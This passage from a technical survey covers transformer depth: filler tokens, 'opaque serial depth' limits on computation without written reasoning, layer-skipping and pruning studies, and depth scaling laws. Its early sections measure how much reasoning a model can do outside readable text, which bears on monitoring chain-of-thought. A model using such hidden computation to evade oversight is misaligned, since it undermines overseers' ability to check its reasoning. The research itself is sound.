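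A polynomial number of blank tokens, such as "...", lets a transformer simulate wider circuits, but the number of layers still limits the circuit's depth. In the construction from *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025), each blank token acts as a gate or a wire of the circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of gates. All the blanks are present from the start, so none can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

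Extra width in the form of blank tokens can still help. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned parity with blank tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough blank tokens, widening the vectors beyond a modest minimum adds no power. Higher precision does add power, up to a point, and so does running the same layers repeatedly.

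In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt tested whether meaningless text before the answer helps language models solve 907 mostly easy competition math problems. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked equally well. The same model solved 90.6% of the problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

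On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 10%. The same filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, but repeating the problem ten times instead raised it to 68%. A model evidently has to learn to use the extra tokens, and some kinds of filler can reduce accuracy.

### How much can a model do without writing?

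*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a computation can run between one written token and the next by counting the elementary operations in the longest chain that passes through no readable text. Operations that can run in parallel count as one, so adding $n$ numbers in pairs counts as about $\log_2 n$ operations. The paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

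Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big).$$

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the count is 2,624. Doubling the width raises it to 2,752, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 5,248. The count has grown slowly in recent years, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Companies seldom publish the depth of closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

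Other designs could raise the count quickly. Running the same layers several times before writing a token multiplies it by the number of runs, and feeding vectors instead of text back into the model does the same. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising a whole draft over many passes. Its count is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

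These counts limit how many steps a model can take but do not show how many it uses. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. They report that GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that took people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval, 167 to 691 days).

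That is roughly a hundredfold increase in seven years, far more than the growth in depth, so extra layers cannot explain most of it. Newer models may do more useful computation in each layer, or may have memorized facts and procedures that people have to work out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. A question that takes a person three minutes may need only a few dependent steps if the model can do the rest in parallel.

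In controlled training, however, even large models struggled with chained lookups. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models on seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. When the year was stated directly and there was no unrelated text around the sentences, every model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. When the answer took two lookups, even 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens did not reliably beat random guessing, which is right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and only without the unrelated text. By the $k$-hop formula, two lookups of this general kind need only three layers.

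## Do the later layers of large language models build on the earlier ones?

In most of the language models researchers have tested, layers in the first half build on one another's results, while most layers in the second half make nearly independent adjustments to the prediction of the next token. Those adjustments still matter. Removing a quarter of a model's layers can leave its scores on multiple-choice exams almost unchanged while taking away much of its ability to do arithmetic.

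Such tests need access to a model's internal vectors, so they cover only open models. Csordás and colleagues ran the most detailed ones on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Qwen models from Alibaba. Most of their results come from ten randomly chosen problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They chose mathematics because it should require combining intermediate results.

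Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher even after accounting for width. They wanted to know whether the extra layers carry out longer computations or spread the same computation over more steps.

### The size and direction of each layer's output

A layer adds $a_l+m_l$ to the residual stream $h_l$. The relative size of this contribution is

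$$\frac{\|a_l+m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. It happens partly because the stream grows longer as layers add to it, a side effect of pre-layer normalization. Each layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so only the stream's direction affects its output. A contribution a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by less than six degrees.

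The direction of the contributions also changes near the middle. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's contribution and the residual stream. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value means it erases some of it, and a value near zero means it writes something new. After a short positive phase near the input, layers in the rest of the first half mostly erase existing information, while those in the second half mostly strengthen it. But a layer that strengthens old information while writing new information also has a positive cosine, so a positive value does not rule out new results.

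Neither measurement shows whether later layers use what a layer wrote, because a vector's length doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is to them.

### Skipping one layer at a time

To test for such dependence, Csordás and colleagues passed a text through the model and recorded each layer's contribution $c_l$. They then passed the same text through again without layer $s$ and recorded the new contributions $\bar c_l$. The effect of layer $s$ on a later layer $l$ is

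$$\frac{\|c_l-\bar c_l\|}{\|c_l\|}.$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and all ten problems, in case the model needs some late layers only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changes much of what the later layers add, but skipping one in the second half changes little. Skipping a late layer still alters the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one, so the late layers matter for the current token. They affect the output directly instead of supplying results to other layers.

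In a second version of the test, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But this alone would suggest a gradual decline, whereas the measured drop is abrupt.

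The test also keeps the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, the late layers help determine each next token, which then becomes input for everything that follows. Skipping a late layer could change one word and, as a result, the rest of the answer. The experiment does not measure this effect, so it does not show that late layers are unimportant in long answers.

### Reading the prediction early

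The logit lens extracts a prediction from the middle of a model by applying the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions begin to approach the final one near the middle of the model, where the layers' effect on later tokens also fades. They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

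Later layers can change which token the model predicts as they refine its prediction. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read the model's top guess after each layer using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, the top guess after the first layer is one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, while the final prediction is one of them about a third of the time. Later layers replace about 80% of those early guesses.

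On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D reach the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, and the later layers determine which one ranks first. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens. They took the vector at a given layer from a question whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was late. This shows that by the later layers, the vector already determined the kind of answer.

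*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) finds the layer after which a model's top prediction for each token no longer changes. The share of tokens whose prediction settles in the last quarter of the layers ranges from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeds half in five of the six models studied. This measurement may overstate how late predictions settle, because a layer's vector can contain the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet decode. Still, the results suggest that the last layers do more than refine a finished answer.

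### Do larger models compute anything new?

A larger model might use its extra layers to continue the computation where a smaller model stops. Its early layers would then resemble the smaller model's layers, and its last layers would contain results that the smaller model never computes. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. They trained one map for each pair of layers, 1,344 in total.

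The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, layer 24 of the larger model corresponds roughly to layer 14 of the smaller one. This suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. However, the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the best match may not be close, so whatever the linear maps fail to predict could still be new.

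Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these tests into numbers. They looked for the layer at which a model passes from building up information to refining its prediction, and defined it in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine between contributions and the stream turns from negative to positive;
- the layer where the logit lens prediction is close enough to the final one that their divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, has fallen below half its maximum;
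- the layer where the five most likely tokens under the lens first overlap by more than 30% with the final five.

The table shows this effective depth on GSM8K as a share of each model's layers. The R1 models are versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning.

| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | Divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Instruct | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
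| 7B Instruct | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B Instruct | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B Instruct | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |
| 1.5B R1 | 28 | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| 7B R1 | 28 | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| 14B R1 | 48 | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| 32B R1 | 64 | 67% | 88% | 92% |

By the cosine measure, the share stays roughly constant as models grow, so a deeper model has more layers on both sides of the transition. Training on long reasoning does not raise the share, so Hu and colleagues attribute the R1 models' better reasoning to the text the models write before answering, which lets them continue a computation over many passes.

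The measures give different estimates of how many layers contribute little. In this table, the cosine measure assigns 25 to 39% of the layers to refinement, while the overlap of the top five assigns only 4 to 14%. The estimates can also vary widely between tasks. For the smallest R1 model, the divergence measure gives 7% on GSM8K, 75% on a test of everyday common sense and 89% on contest mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. The figures are better evidence that models of different sizes behave alike than that any particular fraction of layers contributes little.

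The division into two halves does not hold for every model. Csordás and colleagues found that in Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly build on results from earlier tokens. These layers store information in the residual stream, and the model starts to combine it across tokens at around layer 40. A single layer around that depth draws on the outputs of many earlier layers, and the late layers contribute more than the early ones.

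### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in successive steps, a problem with more steps might use later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. If all 80 layers mattered equally, the score would be 40.5, and if only the first 40 mattered, it would be 20.5. They calculated it for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions with each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

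They also replaced a single token's vector with an uninformative average, at one layer at a time, to see how deep into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model. The numbers for later steps did not matter for more layers than the numbers for earlier steps, although they should have if the model did one step after another.

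These results count against step-by-step computation within a single pass, but they don't rule out other kinds of composition. The doubling construction for pointer chains, for example, needs only one more layer to follow four hops instead of two. A difference of one layer out of 80 would be hard to detect in the depth score, especially with 20 questions per group. The difficulty levels in MATH are also only a rough guide to how many dependent steps a problem requires.

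Hu and colleagues likewise found that effective depth was about the same for common-sense questions, school mathematics and contest mathematics. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that both studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged their measurements over too many tokens. Their own study used short family stories with single-token answers. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had chains of two to ten relationships, with 100 stories for each length.

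In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer emerging at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, the answer to short chains began to emerge several layers earlier than the answer to long chains. Curth and colleagues also swapped vectors between a story and a copy with one relationship changed, to trace when information moved between tokens. Models generally used more layers to move this information when the chain was longer. The evidence is limited because each test used at most 30 stories, and part of the pattern disappeared in stories with more varied relationships.

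Training on the task made the effect clearer. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of small GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, harder stories took more layers. But the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers made restricted updates to only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories. These models' early predictions no longer showed harder stories taking more layers, although the swapping test still did. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model needs some layers for other work, such as assembling words from fragments.

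Csordás and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems. Their overall measure of depth rose, but individual problems showed little change except at the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic, some of them with shared layers, did use more layers for later steps. A transformer can therefore learn to use its depth this way, even if ordinary language training seldom makes it do so.

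### Protein models

The same pattern occurs in transformers trained on proteins instead of human language. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, tested 26 protein language models from seven families. These models read a protein as a string of amino acids and learn by predicting hidden or upcoming ones.

Many protein language models read in both directions, so they have no "later" tokens. To test these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the amino acids in 40 randomly chosen proteins, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect on hidden amino acids at other positions. In the ESM2 family, whose largest model has 15 billion parameters, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and the contrast with earlier layers grew as the models got larger. They also used each layer to predict the effects of mutations and compared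 the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the larger ESM2 models, the middle layers already gave strong predictions, and the last layers improved them only slightly.

ESM3, which can read a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, behaves differently. Its mutation predictions hardly improve until after the first 60% of its layers. The early layers represent a protein in nearly the same way whether the model receives the sequence or the structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers convert the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation starts. Late layers also had weak effects in the ProGen3 family, whose models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the pattern did not become stronger with size.

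Late layers can therefore have little influence even in models that don't predict the next word. ESM3 shows that where the low-influence layers are in the network can depend on the model's input.

### Removing layers altogether

Removing layers is a more practical test of whether a model needs them. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for blocks of consecutive layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction. They deleted such a block, connected the layers on either side, and fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the mismatch. The best blocks to delete were usually in the later part of the model, but did not include the last layer.

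On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat until a large share of the layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45 to 55% of the layers were removed from Llama 2 models, about 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. On GSM8K, removing any share of the layers made Llama 2 70B worse.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed about a quarter of the layers without fine-tuning, choosing those that changed the direction of the residual stream least. When they removed 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers, its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the paper's main table, or to 52.2 according to the text. When they removed 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

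A multiple-choice test can hide the damage caused by removing a layer, because the model only has to rank the right option above three others. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, demonstrated this by removing single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities a model gave to the available answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused substantial losses. On GSM8K, removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

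Writing out the reasoning is not the whole explanation. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 70B, its accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Their model was much larger than those of Song and colleagues, and they repaired it after removing layers. Before losing any layers, it scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so the test may have been insensitive to the removal.

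Removing layers is especially harmful to long reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that normally solve more problems when they can write for longer. Qwen3-8B still benefited from extra writing after losing one layer, but not after losing two or three. Losing one layer was enough to badly impair s1.1-7B, which often found a correct intermediate result and then got stuck repeating the same sentence or questioning its own work. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered only some of the performance Qwen3-8B had lost.

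Even a little damage per token can ruin a long answer. Suppose that removing a layer adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each token. An answer of 100 tokens would avoid such a mistake about 90% of the time, but one of 5,000 tokens would avoid it less than 1% of the time. Multiple-choice accuracy would barely change with so little damage per token.

Removing layers also damages specific skills. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models small sums such as $(7+5)-6$ and examined only the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning the shortened models on answers generated by the original models raised it to 51.1%. One shortened model set up a word problem correctly but calculated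 $32\times6$ as 364 instead of 192. Removing one particular layer from a Qwen model sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in its code.

Most of these losses were hard to repair. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a shortened Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing an answer. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all the weights of shortened models on GSM8K problems, which should have helped them recover on that test. Llama scored 79.3% before the removal, 0.9% after it, and 51.5% after retraining. Qwen scored 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%.

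They also tested Minitron, a public model with half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which its developers had retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it still reached only about half the original GSM8K score. Its developers report better results after additional stages of training, so enough data and compute may restore the lost abilities.

### Circuits that cross several layers

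Interpretability researchers have traced many computations in which a later layer uses an earlier layer's result. They call the connected components that carry out such a computation a circuit. Induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase, are part of a simple circuit that spans two layers.

Models also assemble words in two stages, which *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces in twelve language models. Attention heads first pass a weak signal from the previous fragment of a word to the last one. The MLP then combines that signal with the last fragment's own vector. This process begins in the first layers and happens mostly in the first 6 to 30% of the model.

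Csordás and colleagues found signs of circuits in Llama 3.1 70B as well. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread any further. Most pairs of layers had little direct effect on each other, but a few had a strong one, including some that were far apart. The researchers also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who in 2025 described many circuits in a language model, including one for addition. These circuits build an operation from simpler parts. But Csordás and colleagues found no model, in their own tests or in earlier work, that sometimes outputs the result of such an operation directly and at other times feeds it into another complex operation.

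A model can have both circuits and weakly connected late layers because a circuit may need only a few of the model's layers. In an 80-layer model, a computation with four dependent steps can finish in the first half, leaving dozens of layers to adjust the prediction.

The later layers can all affect the output without affecting one another. Suppose the right token scores 2 points higher than its closest rival, and each of 20 late layers contributed 0.1 points to that lead. Removing one layer reduces the lead to 1.9 points, even if the other 19 work as before. Removing all 20 leaves a tie. If the lead had been only 0.05 points, removing one layer would have changed the answer. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses the term "ensemble averaging" for cases where layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel.

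Averaging would explain why many models get worse gradually as they lose layers, but not why removing one particular layer can ruin arithmetic or the matching of parentheses. Some late layers evidently perform operations that the rest of the model cannot replace, even though most inputs do not require them. Csordás and colleagues measured the largest effect over all tokens to catch such rare uses, but they looked at only ten school mathematics problems, which is a small sample for this purpose.

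Which layers look redundant therefore depends on the task. A model may need a layer to add three numbers even if it can pass an exam without that layer. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites direct evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found that the layers that seem redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to identify them.

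## How fast does a language model's loss fall as layers are added?

The part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the layers about halves that part. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats raises the typical probability of the right token by about 1%.

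### Three ways to use an extra layer

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare three accounts of what added layers do. The first is composition, in which each layer computes something new from the results of earlier layers. The second is that layers move the residual stream along a smooth path in steps, which become shorter as the model gets deeper. The third is ensemble averaging, in which extra layers cancel more of the error.

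These accounts predict different changes in the residual stream. If layers compose, a deeper model should start with the same steps as a shallower one and then add more, and easy tokens should stop changing early. If layers take smooth steps or average out errors, they should all change the stream by similar amounts, and those amounts should be smaller in a deeper model. The direction of the changes distinguishes smooth steps from averaging, because neighbouring steps on a smooth path point nearly the same way, while independent errors point in unrelated directions.

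Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of the Pythia models turns the residual stream, using about two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it by much smaller, fairly even angles. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, and updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave similar results.

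The shrinking angles are good evidence that a deeper model does not repeat a shallower model's steps and then add more. Their evenness is weaker evidence against composition, because an angle measures how far a layer moves the residual stream, not what the layer computes. For example, in the doubling construction for pointer chains, every layer makes the same kind of update at every token, but each layer's update depends on the previous layer's.

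### Fitting the loss

To measure the effect of depth on the loss itself, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues used results from Chinchilla, a 2022 study that trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

$$L=L_0+\frac{a}{m^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{\ell^{\beta}}+\frac{c}{D^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $m$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of layers and $D$ the number of training tokens. Because text is partly unpredictable, a constant loss $L_0$ would remain even with unlimited size and data. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the quantity halves its term. Liu and Gore later refitted nearly the same data in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026).

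| Fit | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 203 points | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Original, with $\ell-2$ in place of $\ell$ | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Refit, 235 points | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |

The second row excludes the first and last layers because they behave differently from the rest. The original fit also drops the 40 points with the highest losses, most from models early in training. Its predictions differ from the measured losses by 0.4% on average and are equally accurate on held-out points.

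The depth exponent is the least certain of the three. Its estimate is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.6 to 1.8. Doubling the depth could therefore remove from 34% to 71% of the depth term. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a much narrower range, $1.01\pm0.02$. The two error estimates should roughly agree, and until someone explains the difference, it is safer to use the wider one. The formula also assumes that width, depth and data contribute separately and that each contribution is a power law, and a good fit does not prove either assumption.

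With the exponents fixed at 1, 1 and ⅓, Liu and Gore obtain

$$L\approx\frac{381}{m}+\frac{2.98}{\ell}+\frac{1084}{D^{1/3}}+1.785.$$

The depth term is 0.149 nats for 20 layers, 0.075 for 40, 0.037 for 80 and 0.019 for 160. At the same width, going from 20 layers to 40 therefore lowers the loss about four times as much as going from 80 to 160, although the second change adds four times as many layers.

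### Averaging or smooth steps?

Averaging and a smooth path can both produce a power law, but with different exponents. On a smooth path, each of $\ell$ steps has length $1/\ell$ and an error of order $1/\ell^2$. If the errors are independent, they add up to about $\sqrt\ell/\ell^2=\ell^{-3/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as $\ell^{-3}$. In averaging, each layer makes an estimate that gets weight $1/\ell$, and the error of each estimate does not shrink as layers are added. If these errors are also independent, the total error is about $\sqrt\ell/\ell=\ell^{-1/2}$, and the loss falls as $\ell^{-1}$.

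Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this reasoning on small residual networks without attention. A 128-layer "teacher" network turned random vectors of 32 numbers into probabilities for 128 possible outputs, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. The teacher and students had the same width, so only depth limited the students. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, the stream followed a smooth path, and the depth exponent of fully trained students approached 3. When each layer had its own random weights, the stream moved more like a random walk, and the exponent stayed near 1.

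The researchers then gave the students a more accurate kind of step, which first estimates the midpoint and uses it to make the full move. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the random one. The random teacher's students also resembled Pythia in that their updates were similar in size across layers, became smaller in deeper networks, and pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

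An exponent near 1 is not enough to identify averaging. Students of the smooth teacher also had exponents near 1 early in training, and for much longer if the teacher gave most of the probability to a few outputs, as language models often do. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues set this explanation aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training has converged. But the Chinchilla fit separates that loss from the effect of limited training only if the two add, which the fit assumes. Averaging is the best supported of the three accounts for most layers, because both the layers' updates and the loss resemble what averaging would produce, though Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism might produce the same measurements.

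### Why attention layers might average

Many theories of scaling attribute power laws to the data. If some features of the data are much stronger or more common than others, and a model learns those first, its loss can fall as a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the features weaken. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a depth law of this kind for linear attention, which omits the softmax that turns attention scores into positive weights summing to 1.

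The model receives a list of vectors with numerical labels and must predict the label of a new vector. In one construction for this task, the share of a direction still unlearned after $L$ layers is about $(1-r)^L$, where $r$ is the data's variance in that direction divided by its variance in the strongest direction. After ten layers, a direction with $r=0.5$ has about 0.1% left to learn, while one with $r=0.01$ has about 90% left. Summing over many such directions gives a loss that falls as a power law in depth.

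*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares linear attention with ordinary softmax attention on two versions of this task. In the easier version, the model can find the matching vector in the list and copy its label. Linear attention improved with depth, with exponents from about 1.1 to 3.3 depending on the data. Softmax attention solved the task with one layer because it could put nearly all its attention weight on the matching vector.

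In the harder version, the target is the average label of the two most similar vectors. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above its final plateau fell roughly as $1/L$ for every data distribution tested, and the model learned strong and weak directions at similar rates.

In this model, the prediction is the average of $L$ separate predictions, one from each layer. Let $A$ be the average squared error of a single layer, and $C$ the average product of the errors of two different layers. Expanding the square gives

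$$\text{loss}=C+\frac{A-C}{L}.$$

$C$ is the error that the layers share, which averaging cannot remove. $A-C$ measures how much their errors differ. If $A=3$ and $C=1$, the loss is 3 with one layer, 2 with two, 1.5 with four and 1.2 with ten. The formula always holds for an average, but it gives inverse-depth scaling only if $A$ and $C$ approach constants as layers are added. Peng and colleagues found that both approach constants.

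The result explains why similar attention layers can keep reducing the loss, but averaging is partly built into the experiment, because every layer reads the same fixed list and cannot use another layer's result. Peng and colleagues also tried a version in which inputs and labels share one stream and each layer works on the previous layer's output. The loss again fell approximately as $1/L$ beyond moderate depth.

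Other changes weakened the pattern. When the model had to average 16 labels instead of two, the fitted exponents dropped to between 0.79 and 0.88. When its layers could also update the list, the loss on the 16-label task stopped falling after a few layers. Peng and colleagues suggest that averaging matters most when a prediction depends on a few tokens, but do not claim to have shown that averaging occurs in full language models.

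### The best shape for a fixed budget

Designers often increase width and depth in proportion, although Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan noted that existing theory could not justify this as the best use of compute. The inverse laws for width and depth supply a justification if the aim is the lowest loss for a given number of parameters. A transformer has about $N=12m^2\ell$ parameters, not counting embeddings. Substituting $\ell=N/(12m^2)$ into the width and depth terms, with both exponents set to 1, we need to minimize

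$$\frac am+\frac b\ell=\frac am+\frac{12\,b\,m^2}{N}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m^3=\frac{aN}{24\,b},\qquad \frac m\ell=\frac{a}{2b}.$$

Width and depth should therefore both grow as $N^{1/3}$. The width term is then twice the depth term, and their sum falls as $N^{-1/3}$. A model with eight times as many parameters should be twice as wide and twice as deep, and its size-dependent loss should be half as large. Chinchilla's original analysis, which did not separate width from depth, found an exponent of 0.34 for the number of parameters.

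Liu and Gore estimate the best ratio of width to depth as 64 from the Chinchilla data and 37 from Pythia. The exact ratio matters little, because halving or doubling it from 64 raises the size-dependent loss by only 5 or 6%. They estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss, which also includes the data term, by less than 5%, although their formula gives closer to 7% at both ends of that range. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's shape had little effect on its loss.

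Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, concluded instead that useful depth grows only with the logarithm of width. They analysed transformers without softmax, ReLU or normalization. Each layer in these networks multiplies three copies of its input, so $L$ layers can combine $(3^L-1)/2$ input vectors in one product, which is 121 for five layers and 29,524 for ten. The number of combinations soon exceeds what a stream of limited width can hold.

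The measure of capacity is the separation rank. Divide the inputs into two groups, and the separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the network's function as a sum, where each term is a function of one group times a function of the other. Up to a depth proportional to the logarithm of the width, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if its width grows doubly exponentially with the deeper one's depth. Beyond that depth, adding layers and adding width increase the separation rank at similar rates.

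Levine and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and extrapolated from the best shapes to larger models. The next table compares their projections with the shapes given by Liu and Gore's ratio of 64.

| Parameters | GPT-3 family: layers × width | Levine and colleagues | Ratio of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 | 30 × 1,900 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 | 64 × 4,100 |
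| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 | 153 × 9,800 |
| 1 trillion | none | 95 × 30,100 | 273 × 17,500 |

The two approaches agree on the best depth at 13 billion parameters but differ almost threefold at a trillion. By Liu and Gore's formula, the two trillion-parameter shapes differ in loss by only about 0.011 nats, which would be hard to detect. Testing which theory is right therefore requires models whose shapes are far from the best one.

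Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes at twelve fixed sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. Their fitted curve has depth growing as $N^{0.46}$ and width as $N^{0.27}$, so depth grows faster than either theory predicts. The models were small, processed text one byte at a time, and were matched at each size by parameter count but not by compute.

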